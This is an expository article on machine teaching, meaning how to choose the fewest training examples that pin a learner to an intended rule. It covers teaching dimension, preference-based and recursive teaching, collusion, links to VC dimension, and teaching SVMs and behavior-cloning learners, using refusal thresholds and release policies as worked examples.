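# Choosing training examples that pin down intended behavior at the boundaries

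## Teaching a behavior by chosen examples

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose training examples so that a learner arrives at a rule the teacher already knows. In ordinary machine learning, by contrast, an algorithm looks for a rule that fits the data it is given. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, gave machine teaching its standard mathematical form, and Shinohara and Miyano independently arrived at much the same framework.

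The problem arises whenever a person knows the right behavior but cannot convey that knowledge directly. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a geologist who wants students to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. She knows the boundaries between the categories but cannot transfer that knowledge directly to her students, so she chooses rock samples to show them. In another example, a person wants software to extract certain facts from web pages. They know exactly which facts they want and can mark them on a page, but may be unable to write down the model that would find them.

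Developers of language models are in a similar position. They can describe the intended behavior in prose, and some do at length, but training still relies heavily on examples of good responses, and the model must then respond well to inputs it hasn't seen. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, bases one of its training methods on the hypothesis that examples of good behavior can fail because they underspecify the intended generalization, meaning that several rules fit the same examples but lead to different behavior on inputs outside the training set.

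Suppose a new clerk learns a shop's return policy by watching the manager, who accepts returns up to 30 days after purchase. This policy is the target rule, which assigns every input the response the teacher intends. The clerk assumes there is some last day for returns. The policies "accept up to day N", one for each N, therefore make up the rule class, which is all the rules the learner could end up with. The clerk sees the manager accept a return on day 12 and refuse one on day 45. Every last day from 12 to 44 still fits, and those 33 policies are the version space, the rules in the class that fit every example so far. The manager could have narrowed these to one policy by accepting a return on day 30 and refusing one on day 31. Those two cases form a teaching set, a set of examples from which a given learner arrives at the target rule and no other. Each is also a boundary example, an input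 close to the point where the right response changes.

Examples can also be demonstrations or preference pairs. A demonstration is an example of the intended behavior itself, as when the clerk watches the manager serve a customer. A preference pair is two responses with a mark showing which is better, as when the clerk drafts two replies to an angry email and the manager marks the better one. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, much as a clerk who has worked in other shops for years might spend a single morning on this shop's cases. Fine-tuning makes the rule class hard to describe because the learner already has habits that this teacher did not give it.

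OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, uses a small number of examples. Most show one compliant and one non-compliant answer, "often on a hard prompt near an important decision boundary". In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer provides the plan, while the non-compliant one first asks the user to address some ethical questions. OpenAI writes the document mainly for people, so the example shows how an organization locates a boundary. It doesn't show whether a model trained on a few such cases would find the boundary in the same place.

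### A refusal threshold worked in full

Suppose a filter gives every request to an assistant a risk score, a whole number from 0 to 1,000. The assistant should answer requests below some threshold and refuse those at or above it. The threshold may be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, so there are 1,000 possible rules. The learner is given these rules but isn't told that the correct threshold is 620. Each example pairs a score with the right response, and the task is to narrow the 1,000 rules down to one.

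Under random sampling, requests come in with scores spread evenly over the range, and someone labels them without choosing which ones to include. After 99 of these, neighboring scores lie about 10 apart on average. In *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, Xiaojin Zhu (2013) measures the learner's uncertainty by this average spacing, which is 1/(n+1) of the range for n cases. The gap around one fixed threshold is about twice as wide, because a fixed point is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one. The nearest answered case is about 10 below 620 and the nearest refused case about 10 above, which leaves a gap of about 20 scores and about 20 rules in the version space. Doubling the number of cases only halves the gap. To settle the threshold exactly, the scores 619 and 620 must both turn up, which takes about 1,500 random cases on average.

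Only two of the 99 cases, the highest answered one and the lowest refused one, determine the version space, so deleting the other 97 would not change it.

In active learning, the learner picks the inputs and someone else supplies the labels. The best plan here is to query the middle of the remaining range, because either label eliminates half the remaining rules. The learner queries 500 and gets the label "answer", so the threshold lies between 501 and 1,000. It queries 750 and gets "refuse", which leaves 501 to 750. The remaining queries are 625, 562, 594, 610, 618, 622, 620 and 619, and after the tenth query only the threshold of 620 fits.

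A teacher who knows the threshold needs two cases: 619 with "answer" and 620 with "refuse". The first removes every threshold up to 619, and the second removes every threshold from 621 up. (If the threshold is at either end of the scale, one case is enough.) The teacher never needs more than two cases, however fine the scale is. With a million scores instead of a thousand, the active learner would need about 20 questions, and random sampling would need a thousand times as many cases as before to leave the same 20 or so rules. Zhu and colleagues compare the three methods for a threshold anywhere between 0 and 1. For an error of 0.001, random sampling takes on the order of 1,000 examples, active learning around 10, and teaching 2.

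The active learner's last two questions, 620 and 619, were exactly the cases the teacher would have shown at the start. This is expected because a learner that identifies a rule by asking questions ends up with a list of labeled cases that only one rule fits. Such a list is a teaching set, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest teaching set, as Goldman and Kearns observe for rule classes in general. In *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) conclude that an active learner can never learn faster than a passive one with an optimal teacher. For rules that require some combination of six yes-or-no features, they calculate that an optimal teacher needs at most 7 examples, while a learner that asks its own questions needs between 10 and 64. Random sampling needs 96 just to bring the error down to 10 percent with 95 percent probability.

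The advantage of active learning over random sampling is less dependable. To learn a threshold to within error ε, random sampling needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε, while active learning needs a number proportional to log(1/ε), an exponential saving. In *Interactive Machine Learning*, Yinglun Zhu (2023) uses the threshold as the standard illustration but cautions that savings this large typically appear only for fairly simple rule classes with a favorable kind of label noise.

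Goldman and Kearns require that a teaching set lead every learner that fits its data to the target rule, including learners that have no prior agreement with the teacher. The pair 619 and 620 meets this requirement. The requirement rules out secret codes, such as an agreement that whatever score the teacher shows is the threshold, with or without a label. That code would let the teacher convey the threshold with a single example, but the same trick would make almost any rule teachable with one example.

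### The general form of the problem

The threshold is one instance of an optimization problem that Zhu and colleagues state for any learner. Write D for the set of examples and θ̂ for the rule the learner ends up with. The teacher looks for the D that solves

minimize TeachingCost(D), subject to TeachingRisk(θ̂) ≤ ε, where θ̂ = MachineLearning(D).

TeachingCost measures the effort of providing or absorbing the examples, TeachingRisk measures how far the learned rule falls short of what the teacher wants, and ε is the largest shortfall the teacher will accept. If TeachingCost is the number of cases and ε is zero, the solution for the threshold is the pair above. A teacher who accepts an error of 10 scores in either direction still needs two cases but has more freedom in placing them, and could use 609 with "answer" and 630 with "refuse". In another version of the problem, TeachingCost has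 a fixed limit and the teacher minimizes TeachingRisk within it.

The effort of learning can depend on more than the number of examples. Zhu considers a learner with poor perception, such as a young child or a robot, who finds two examples harder to learn from when they are closer together. If the effort is a constant c divided by the distance between the examples, the best pair lies c apart with the threshold in the middle. For a threshold of 620 and c equal to 10, the best pair is 615 and 625. The teacher leaves this gap because a closer pair would add more effort than the extra precision is worth.

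The last part of the formula, the learner, causes most of the difficulty because the teacher has to predict what it will learn from D to choose D well. Zhu and colleagues describe a range of situations, from a teacher who knows the learning algorithm and its settings to one who can only feed in data and look at the result. The formula also applies when the teacher is malicious. An attacker who sends specially written emails to a spam filter that keeps updating, so that certain spam later gets through, is solving the same problem with a different target rule.

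### What the figure of two takes for granted

Two cases were enough in the example because the learner knew that the rule was a threshold on the risk score. If it had allowed for any pattern of answers and refusals, the two cases would have settled the response to two scores and left the other 999 open. Real learners fall somewhere in between. Suppose the request that scored 619 was short and polite and the one that scored 620 was long and rude. Then "refuse long requests" and "refuse rude requests" both fit the two cases as well as the intended rule does. The teacher can prevent this by matching the two requests on everything except the score, if she knows which features to match and can find or write such a pair. A teacher who cannot match them may do better to start with extreme cases, which *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Xiaojin Zhu, 2012) argues for when many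 features might be relevant to the rule.

The labels also had to be right. If the teacher mistakenly marks 620 as "answer", the thresholds from 621 to 1,000 remain, all 380 of them wrong, and nothing in the two examples reveals the mistake. A random sample of 99 has more examples than necessary, but the extra ones give some protection that a small teaching set lacks. A wrong label on a score of 900 would contradict all the refusals below it, and someone could catch it.

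The advantage of teaching over the other two methods comes from the teacher's knowledge of the boundary, and it shrinks as that knowledge gets vaguer. In the example, she knew the cut-off to the unit. People who judge requests for a living are often sure of the clear cases but much less sure of the exact point where their answer would change. If a teacher is confident only that 600 is acceptable and 640 is not, she can honestly label those two scores, but 40 rules still fit her two examples. That is about twice as many as random sampling left, though random sampling needed 99 correct labels, some of them quite close to the cut-off.

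Finally, the learner had to reason from the cases to the rule without mistakes. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) drop this assumption in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* because neither people nor language models learning from a few examples meet it.

### Four questions for any case

Theorems about small rule classes and fine-tuning experiments on language models differ in almost everything, but the same four questions apply to both.

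A description of the learner includes its rule class, what it does when several rules fit the examples, and how much of this the teacher knows. One sentence was enough to describe the learner in the threshold example, but for a language model the description is usually a guess.

A teacher's choice of examples depends on which inputs are available. Some teachers can invent any input, while others must pick from an existing pool. If the pool had been the 99 random requests, the best any teacher could have done is pick the two nearest the threshold, which would still have left a gap of 20.

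The examples settle the response to every input on which all the remaining rules agree. The 99 random cases settled nearly the whole scale, everything up to roughly 610 and from roughly 630 up, including hundreds of scores that never appeared among the examples.

In the threshold example, the training examples leave only the handful of scores inside the gap undecided. Those scores are easy to list, but nobody can list the rules that a fine-tuned language model might have learned from its examples. Experimenters have to test the model on new inputs, so they find only the ambiguities they thought to test for.

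## How few examples fix a rule when the learner keeps every rule that fits

A teacher who doesn't know how a learner chooses among fitting rules has to leave it only one. Goldman and Kearns measure how many examples this takes by the teaching dimension. For a rule c in a class C,

TD(c, C) = the size of the smallest set of labeled examples that fits c and no other rule in C,

TD(C) = the largest value of TD(c, C) over all rules c in C.

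The teaching dimension of a rule is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of a class is the largest teaching dimension of any rule in it. The teacher may use a different set for each target rule. Shinohara and Miyano studied the same kind of learner but asked only whether the number of examples needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. They called a class that meets this condition teachable by examples.

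### Rules that require several features at once

Suppose a records office releases a file only if the person asking has proved their identity, signed a consent form and paid a fee. The request form also records three things that don't matter: whether the request came by email, whether it came from a lawyer, and whether the file is more than ten years old. A new clerk knows that the policy is a conjunction, which means that a request must meet every requirement in it. For each of the six features, the policy may require a yes, require a no, or ignore it, so the rule class has 3⁶ = 729 rules. Five example requests are enough to teach the clerk this policy.

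| Identity | Consent | Fee | Email | Lawyer | Old file | Response | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | release | 64 |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | release | 8 |
| no | yes | yes | no | no | no | refuse | 4 |
| yes | no | yes | no | no | no | refuse | 2 |
| yes | yes | no | no | no | no | refuse | 1 |

After the first release, the policy can either require each of the six features to match that request or ignore it, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 possible rules. The second request matches the first on identity, consent and fee and differs on everything else. The office released both files, so email, lawyer and age of file cannot matter. That leaves 8 rules, each requiring some subset of the other three features. Each refusal then removes the rules that ignore one of those three, halving the number left.

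Four examples would not be enough. If the clerk saw only one release, the policy "release a file only if the request is exactly like this one on all six features" would fit that release and every refusal. The teacher therefore needs at least two releases, and if there are only two, they have to differ on every irrelevant feature. If both requests had come by email, a stricter policy that also required email would still fit, and no refusal could rule it out, because anyone following the stricter policy would refuse everything the office refuses.

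The three refusals are just as necessary. A policy that drops only the identity check differs from the real one only on requests that have consent and the fee but lack proof of identity, so the teacher has to show the office refusing such a request. The same argument applies to consent and to the fee, and no single refusal can establish two of the conditions. If a request lacks both proof of identity and the fee, a clerk who has dropped one of those conditions would still refuse it because of the other.

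Each refusal in the table differs from the first release in a single feature. Two inputs that differ in one detail and call for different responses form a contrast pair. A contrast pair is informative by itself, because the responses can't differ unless the policy depends on the feature that changed. The refusals here could have had any values for email, lawyer and age of file, because the two releases had already settled those. But because the refusals match the first release on these features, the clerk can see that identity matters without having seen the second release.

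Examples of refusals remove only policies that are too loose, so a teacher who shows only refusals has no protection against over-refusal, which means declining a request that the intended rule allows. The teacher also needs examples of releases, which remove policies that are too strict.

For a conjunction that depends on r of n features, Goldman and Kearns prove that the teaching dimension is the smaller of r + 2 and n + 1. Having many irrelevant features doesn't raise this number, so five examples are enough when 3 of 600 features matter. If there are six features and all of them matter, there is no irrelevant feature to vary, and one release and six refusals are enough. These seven examples match the maximum that Cakmak and Thomaz use for six features.

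The clerk needs one fewer example if they know that the policy can only require yes answers. The first release in the table would then show that email, lawyer and age of file don't matter, since the answer to each was no and the office released the file anyway. Besides that release, the clerk would need only the three refusals. The count is the same for a policy of the form "refuse if any of these warning signs is present", with releases and refusals swapped.

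Goldman and Kearns use these results for more complicated policies, such as releasing a file if it meets any one of several sets of conditions. If conditions can require a yes but never a no, the teacher can teach the sets one at a time, using at most one example per condition plus one per set. This works only if the clerk knows how many sets there are. The teacher can force the clerk to add a set by showing a release that the known sets don't explain, but has no similar way to show that the list is complete.

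Another kind of policy is a priority list, in which the first item that applies decides the response. If there are n features and each can trigger an item only by being present, the teacher needs between n and 2n − 1 examples. She first shows each feature alone, which reveals its response. The remaining examples combine features with conflicting responses to show which feature comes first in the list.

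### Boxes

The geometric version of a conjunction is a box with sides parallel to the axes, which sets a lower and an upper limit on each of several scales. Suppose a laboratory accepts a sample only if its temperature is from 4 to 8 degrees and its age is from 2 to 24 hours, both in whole numbers. The teacher shows two accepted samples at opposite corners of this box, at 4 degrees and 2 hours and at 8 degrees and 24 hours. Any box that fits both samples must contain the whole target box.

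She then shows four rejected samples, each one step outside a corner: 3 degrees and 2 hours, 4 degrees and 1 hour, 9 degrees and 24 hours, and 8 degrees and 25 hours. Any larger box would extend past at least one limit and include one of these samples, so only the target box is left.

With d scales, this method takes 2 + 2d examples, and Goldman and Kearns show that the hardest boxes need that many. If there were only one accepted sample, a box containing just that sample would still fit. Each of the 2d limits also needs its own rejected sample, because moving one limit out by a step adds points that moving any other limit would not. Ten scales take 22 examples, whether each scale has a hundred steps or a million. The threshold on risk scores needed only two examples because it had one scale and one limit.

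The smallest teaching set is easy to construct for conjunctions and boxes, but finding it for an arbitrary list of rules is equivalent to the set cover problem. Each input eliminates certain wrong rules, and the teacher wants the fewest inputs that together eliminate all of them. This problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that solves every case. A simple approximation is to keep adding the input that eliminates the most remaining wrong rules, which produces a teaching set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

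### Classes in which the teacher must show every input

These small numbers depend on which policies the clerk rules out in advance. If the policy could assign either response to each of the 64 possible requests, there are 2⁶⁴ possible policies. After 63 examples, two still fit, one for each response to the last request, so the teacher has to show all 64. Contrast pairs lose their advantage here because the clerk can't infer the response to one request from the responses to others.

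A large class isn't necessary for this to happen. Suppose an assistant may receive 64 different requests, and the only possible rules are "refuse nothing" and, for each request, "refuse exactly this one". There are 65 rules, far fewer than the 729 conjunctions. To teach any of the single exceptions, the teacher shows that request with a refusal, and one example is enough. To teach "refuse nothing", she has to show all 64 requests with an answer, because each of them eliminates only the one rule that refuses it. The teaching dimension is 64, one less than the number of rules, which is the highest it can ever be. (Each wrong rule needs at most one example to remove it.)

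Only "refuse nothing" makes this class hard to teach. Without it, the teaching dimension would be 1, and Goldman and Kearns prove that every class with the highest possible dimension has some rule whose removal lowers the dimension to 1. They suggest teaching one of the easy rules first, then listing the inputs on which the target rule differs from it. For "refuse nothing", the teacher would first teach a rule that refuses a single input, then tell the learner that this input should not be refused.

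Conjunctions have the same problem. If the records office might also have the policy "release nothing", teaching that policy takes 64 refusals, because any request left out could be the one the office would grant. Adding this rule to the 729 raises the teaching dimension from 7 to 64.

### Learners that rank the rules

Most learners favor some of the rules that fit over others. A clerk who had seen 20 requests answered and none refused, for example, would probably favor "refuse nothing" over the other 44 possibilities. A teacher who knows the learner's ranking can use it to choose examples. Theorists call this preference-based teaching, which is unrelated to preference pairs.

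In *Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017), the learner chooses the rule it ranks highest among those that fit. The examples then only have to separate the target rule from rules that the learner does not rank below it. Teaching a rule c from a class C therefore takes TD(c, C′) examples, where C′ is C without the rules ranked below c. The preference-based teaching dimension of the class is the number of examples for its hardest rule, under the ranking that makes this number smallest.

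For the single-exception class, the best ranking puts "refuse nothing" first. The learner then assumes there are no exceptions until it sees one, so "refuse nothing" needs no examples and each rule with an exception needs one. This reduces the worst case from 64 examples to 1.

For conjunctions, the helpful ranking favors the policy with the most conditions. After the two releases in the table, 8 rules fit, and the learner picks the most demanding one, which requires identity, consent and fee. The three refusals are then unnecessary. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) prove in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* that two examples are enough for every conjunction, whatever the number of features. Their class includes the policy "release nothing", which the learner ranks first.

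Zilles and colleagues find such rankings through recursive teaching. The procedure removes the rules with the smallest teaching sets in the whole class, then repeats this step on the remaining rules until none are left. The recursive teaching dimension is the largest number of examples that any rule needs when it is removed. In the single-exception class, the procedure first removes all 64 exceptions, which need one example each. That leaves only "refuse nothing", which needs none. A learner that follows this order ranks the rules removed last above those removed first. Gao and colleagues show that the recursive teaching dimension equals the preference-based teaching dimension for finite classes.

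Zilles and colleagues appeal to cooperation to explain why a learner would prefer the most demanding conjunction. If a helpful teacher shows two positive cases that agree on some features, the learner can suppose that the teacher would have varied any feature that didn't matter. They presume that most people would reason this way but offer no experiment to show it. They also point out that favoring the narrowest rule isn't always cooperative. If the class contained the opposite of every conjunction, the helpful guess would be the broadest rule.

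If the teacher guesses the ranking wrong, the clerk can learn the wrong policy. Suppose the clerk favors the policy with the fewest conditions, a common form of preference for simplicity. After the same two releases, the clerk would conclude that the office releases every file. The teacher could correct this by adding the three refusals, which would make the second release unnecessary. The ranking therefore determines which side of the boundary the teacher has to mark. A teacher who doesn't know which clerk she has should show all five examples, which work for both.

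The preference-based number is also optimistic because it assumes the best ranking for the class, while someone teaching an existing learner has to work with the ranking it already has. If the class contains every possible rule, even the best ranking cannot reduce the number of examples needed for the hardest rule. The learner has to rank some rule last, and the teacher must separate that rule from all the others, including those that differ from it on a single input. *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs* (Simon, 2025) gives this as a basic example of a class that needs every input even under recursive teaching. A ranking still reduces the number of examples needed for some rules. A learner that favors rules with fewer refusals needs only three examples to learn a rule with three refusals, but it needs all 64 to learn "refuse everything".

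When rules vary on a continuous scale, ranking them can make a rule teachable with a few examples even if no finite set would otherwise be enough. Suppose a rule accepts every number from 0 up to some limit a, where a can be any number from 0 up to but not including 1. No finite set of examples identifies a, because other limits always fit in the gap between a and the nearest example of a rejected number. If the learner favors the lowest limit that fits, the single example "a is accepted" is enough. Recursive teaching fails here because it has to remove easy rules first, and every limit needs infinitely many examples. Gao and colleagues find a similar contrast for half-spaces, which are rules that accept everything on one side of a flat boundary. With a suitable ranking, half-spaces need at most six examples in any number of dimensions, while their recursive teaching dimension is infinite.

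### Collusion

If the learner can base its conclusion on more than which rules fit, the teacher and learner can use the secret codes that the classical requirement prevents. Theorists call these codes collusion or coding tricks. In an example from Zilles and colleagues, the teacher and learner number all the rules and inputs in advance and agree that the fifth input stands for the fifth rule.

Goldman and Mathias later proposed a less restrictive test. If a set of examples leads the learner to a rule, the learner must still choose that rule after seeing more correctly labeled examples. The numbering code fails this test because a second input would point to a second rule. Preference-based teaching passes because extra correct examples can eliminate other rules but never the target, so if the target was the highest-ranked fitting rule before, it still is.

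Zilles and colleagues also study a scheme, called subset teaching, that fails the test. For example, on a scale of three scores, the assistant might refuse from 1 up, from 2 up, from 3 up, or never. In the classical model, the teacher conveys "from 2 up" by showing 1 answered and 2 refused, and "from 3 up" by showing 2 answered and 3 refused. "1 answered" occurs only in the first of these sets and "3 refused" only in the second, so if the learner knows the sets, the teacher can shorten each one to that single example. But both examples are correct under both rules, so a learner who receives both has a complete message for each rule and cannot tell which one the teacher meant.

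Whether this counts as collusion depends on the definition. Zilles and colleagues say it does not, because the scheme would still work if the inputs were renamed, the rules reordered or the two labels on an input swapped. Gao and colleagues note that no definition is generally accepted, partly because any teaching of an exact rule resembles sending a code. Goldman and Mathias's test is more useful for a teacher who cannot control everything the learner sees, since any scheme that passes it is guaranteed to work even if the learner also sees correct examples that the teacher didn't choose.

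### The relation to VC dimension

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the best-known measure of how hard a class of rules is to learn from random examples. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible pattern of responses to them, some rule in the class produces it. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The number of random examples needed to reach a given accuracy is roughly proportional to the VC dimension.

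Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because no threshold leads to a refusal at a low score and an answer at a higher one. The single-exception class also has VC dimension 1, because none of its rules refuses two requests. The class of all rules on 64 inputs has VC dimension 64. Conjunctions of six features have VC dimension at least 6, as shown by the six requests that each lack exactly one feature. A policy that requires some subset of the features refuses exactly the requests that lack one of those features, so every pattern of refusals and answers on the six requests is possible.

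Goldman and Kearns show that the classical teaching dimension can be far above or far below the VC dimension. In the single-exception class, the teaching dimension is 64 and the VC dimension is 1. For an example of the opposite, suppose a class has 64 rules, each of which refuses one marker request that no other rule refuses, and the rules produce all 64 possible patterns on six other requests. The VC dimension is then 6, but the teaching dimension is 1 because each rule can be identified by its marker alone.

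A closer relation may hold once the learner ranks its rules suitably. In 2015 Simon and Zilles asked whether there is a single constant such that the recursive teaching dimension of every finite class is at most that constant times its VC dimension. The constant would have to be at least 5/3, because Simon cites a class with that ratio. If such a constant exists, every class that is easy to learn from random examples is also easy to teach, provided the learner ranks its rules well.

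The best upper bound so far is quadratic in the VC dimension, d. *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) traces the results that led to it. Kuhlmann proved in 1999 that if d is 1, some rule in the class has a teaching set of one example. For larger d, a 2015 bound grew slowly with the number of rules. A 2016 bound depended only on d but grew exponentially with it, and Hu, Wu, Li and Wang reduced this to order d² in 2017.

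All these proofs find a small teaching set for one rule in the class. One is enough because recursive teaching can remove that rule and repeat the argument on the rest, whose VC dimension is no higher. The proofs find the rule by repeatedly choosing k inputs, and responses to them, that leave as few rules as possible, until only one remains.

Compton and colleagues show that this method cannot prove a linear bound if k is small. With k equal to 1, it can produce teaching sets that grow with the logarithm of the number of rules, even for rectangles, whose VC dimension is at most 4. With k between 2 and a small fraction of d, the sets can still grow with the logarithm of that logarithm. The classes in these proofs contain rules with small teaching sets that the method fails to find, so the result is evidence against this way of proving the conjecture but not against the conjecture itself.

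Simon confirms that the linear bound holds for two families of classes built from graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. In one, each rule picks out a point and some of its neighbors, and in the other, each rule picks out a connected set of points. In both families the recursive teaching dimension equals the VC dimension or is one lower.

Progress has been faster on a related problem, sample compression, which means keeping a few examples from a labeled sample and using them to reconstruct the responses to the whole sample. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that order d² log² d examples, plus a few extra bits of information, are always enough. The previous general bound was exponential in d. An AI system running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof autonomously. The reconstruction uses a fixed order of the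 rules, much like a learner's ranking, but the order is arbitrary and the examples must come from the given sample. In recursive teaching, the ranking suits the class and the teacher can choose any input. The proof does not settle how many examples recursive teaching needs, and in November 2026 Cai and colleagues still cited order d² as the bound.

A similar open question is whether no-clash teaching ever needs more examples per rule than the VC dimension. In this model, the teacher assigns every rule a set of examples that fit it, and no two rules may each fit the other's set. "From 2 up" and "from 3 up" broke this condition in the subset scheme. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026) proves that the VC dimension is enough for one family, in which each rule picks out a point and all its neighbors in a network drawn without crossing lines. Even in this family, deciding whether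 one example per rule is enough is NP-complete.

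## Learners that fit a model or misapply rules

Suppose risk scores can now include fractions, and the assistant should refuse every request that scores 620 or more. No finite set of examples can identify this or any other cut-off on a continuous scale for a learner that only discards the rules its examples contradict. Common machine-learning methods avoid this problem because they use a fixed procedure to compute a single rule from the examples. A teacher who knows the procedure can choose examples that make it produce the right rule. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, calculated how many examples several of these methods need.

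### Teaching a cut-off with a symmetric pair

A maximum-margin learner puts its cut-off midway between the highest score it has seen answered and the lowest it has seen refused, which maximizes the margin, the distance from the cut-off to the nearest example. The support vector machine (SVM), a common method for sorting inputs into two classes, works this way in its simplest form. To teach it a cut-off of 620, the teacher can show 619 answered and 621 refused, or 240 answered and 1,000 refused. Any pair 620 − ε and 620 + ε works.

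This learner puts the cut-off midway between the two examples, so it finds the true limit only when both are equally far from it. If the teacher shows 619 answered and 720 refused, the cut-off lands at 669.5, and the learner answers requests almost 50 points above the true limit, even though one of the examples is nearly on the boundary. The error is always half the difference between the two examples' distances from the true limit.

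A teacher can therefore use two clear cases, but she has to know the cut-off to choose cases equally far from it on either side. If she is sure only that 600 is acceptable and 640 is not, showing those two scores will teach a cut-off of 620, whether or not that is right.

A distant pair also leaves the cut-off easy to move. Suppose the learner has seen 520 answered and 720 refused, and then sees a correctly labelled request at 600. The cut-off moves from 620 to 660. This learner fails Goldman and Mathias's test, which requires that extra correct examples never change the outcome. With a close pair such as 619 and 621, no correct example can move the cut-off more than half a point from 620.

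Symmetry also helps a teacher who cannot invent examples. *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset* (Ma, Nowak and colleagues, 2018) studies a teacher who must choose from n randomly drawn, correctly labeled examples. If a maximum-margin learner trains on all of them, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If it trains only on the pair most nearly centered on the cut-off, its error is of order 1/n², and Ma and colleagues prove that no other selection does better. With 99 random requests, the learner would miss the cut-off of 620 by about 5 points on average if it saw them all, but by less than a tenth of a point if it saw only the best pair. For a learner that keeps every rule that fits the examples, even the two requests nearest the cut-off left a gap of about 20 points.

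The best selection depends on the learner's procedure. Barak-Pelleg and Berend (2026), in *Power and Limits of Subset Selection in Statistical Estimation*, consider learners that estimate a number from a sample of n observations. If the learner takes the average, k well-chosen observations can reduce the error to roughly k!/nᵏ, so three observations can do better than two. If it takes the median, a third observation doesn't help, because the median of any subset is either one observation or the midpoint of two.

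### Exact parameters and decision boundaries

In practice, SVMs and similar methods handle many features at once and tolerate some misfit. Liu and Zhu study learners that choose the weights w, one for each feature, that minimize

(total misfit on the examples) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Most versions also add an unpenalized constant, called the offset, to the weighted sum. Ridge regression uses this scheme to predict a number. SVMs and logistic regression use it to sort inputs into two classes, and logistic regression also gives a probability for each class.

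The teacher may want the learner to end up with particular weights or only with the right decision boundary. The second goal is easier because doubling all the weights and the offset doesn't move the boundary. The exact weights matter if someone relies on the probabilities from logistic regression, since larger weights make the probability change more sharply near the boundary.

| Learner (with offset) | Examples needed for exact parameters | Examples needed for the boundary |
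|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 2 | does not apply |
| SVM | 2⌈λ‖w‖²/2⌉ | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 2⌈λ‖w‖²/0.557⌉ | 2 |

The brackets mean rounding up. The true minimum for exact SVM or logistic parameters may be one lower. The figures apply when at least one target weight is nonzero.

None of these numbers depends on the number of features. Two points determine a flat boundary in any number of dimensions, because the learner puts it halfway between them and at right angles to the line joining them. Boxes needed two more examples for every added scale. The VC dimension of flat boundaries does grow with the number of features, so a teacher can again convey these rules with far fewer examples than random sampling would take.

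The teaching sets for exact SVM parameters consist of two examples, one from each class, each repeated many times. The repetition is necessary because the penalty shrinks the weights toward zero, and each copy offsets this a little.

The penalty also changes how far the examples should be from the cut-off. With the cut-off still at 620, all scores divided by 100, and λ set to 1, the pair 520 and 720 lies a distance of 1 from the cut-off, and one copy of each is enough. The pair 610 and 630 lies at 0.1, and by Liu and Zhu's construction the teacher needs 50 copies of each. With only one copy of each, every cut-off from 130 to the top of the scale gives the same total of misfit and penalty, so the examples don't single out 620. The distant pair therefore teaches this learner with a fiftieth as many examples. The table's figure of two for the boundary relies on the same fact, because a teacher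 who can choose the weights can choose small ones, which correspond to examples far apart.

A ridge regression learner can be taught a rule exactly with few examples, but their labels have to be wrong. Suppose the target rule is "output twice the input", the learner has no offset, and the penalty strength λ is 1. If the teacher shows the input 1 with its correct output of 2, the penalty pulls the learner's multiplier down to 1. To get a multiplier of 2, the teacher has to label the example 4. A teacher who gives only correct labels can get close by using a larger input, such as 10 with an output of 20, which leads to a multiplier of about 1.98, but she can never reach 2 exactly.

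### Choosing which actions to demonstrate

In behavior cloning, a learner watches what an expert does in certain situations, or states, and copies the actions without inferring a reward behind them. Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, ask which states the expert should demonstrate. Their learner describes each action a in state s by a list of numbers φ(s, a), multiplies these by weights w, and takes the action with the highest total. When it sees the expert choose action a in state s, it learns that

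w · (φ(s, a) − φ(s, b)) > 0 for every other action b.

The learner may settle on any weights that satisfy all these inequalities. Although the rule class is infinite here, a finite set of demonstrations can still be enough. The teacher can leave more than one set of weights possible, as long as all of them lead to the expert's action in every state.

In one of their games, a board has six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond. The player should pick the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost of those if several tie. There are 15,624 possible boards. The learner describes each choice by its slot position and number of edges, and two demonstrations teach it the whole rule.

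In the first demonstration, several diamonds tie for the most edges and the expert picks the rightmost, so the learner can infer that position has a positive weight. In the second, the diamond in slot 1 has one more edge than the diamond in slot 6, and the expert picks slot 1, so the learner can infer that one edge outweighs five positions. These two inequalities determine the choice on any other board, because the best diamond either ties with each other diamond on edges and lies further right, or has at least one more edge and lies at most five positions further left.

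An easier second board, with the runner-up in slot 2, would show only that one edge outweighs one position. The learner could still treat an edge as worth three positions and choose the wrong slot when the runner-up is in slot 6. One board also can't provide both demonstrations, because slot 1 can never be the rightmost of several tied slots.

Bharti and colleagues find such demonstrations with an algorithm called TIE, for "Teach using Iterative Elimination". TIE first lists every inequality that the expert's choices imply across all states, then removes each one that follows from the others. An inequality follows from the others if no weights satisfy all of them while violating it, which a linear program can check quickly. Geometrically, the remaining inequalities are the extreme rays of a cone, the edges that determine its shape. In the diamond game, two such inequalities remain. TIE then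 picks the smallest group of states whose demonstrations supply all the remaining inequalities.

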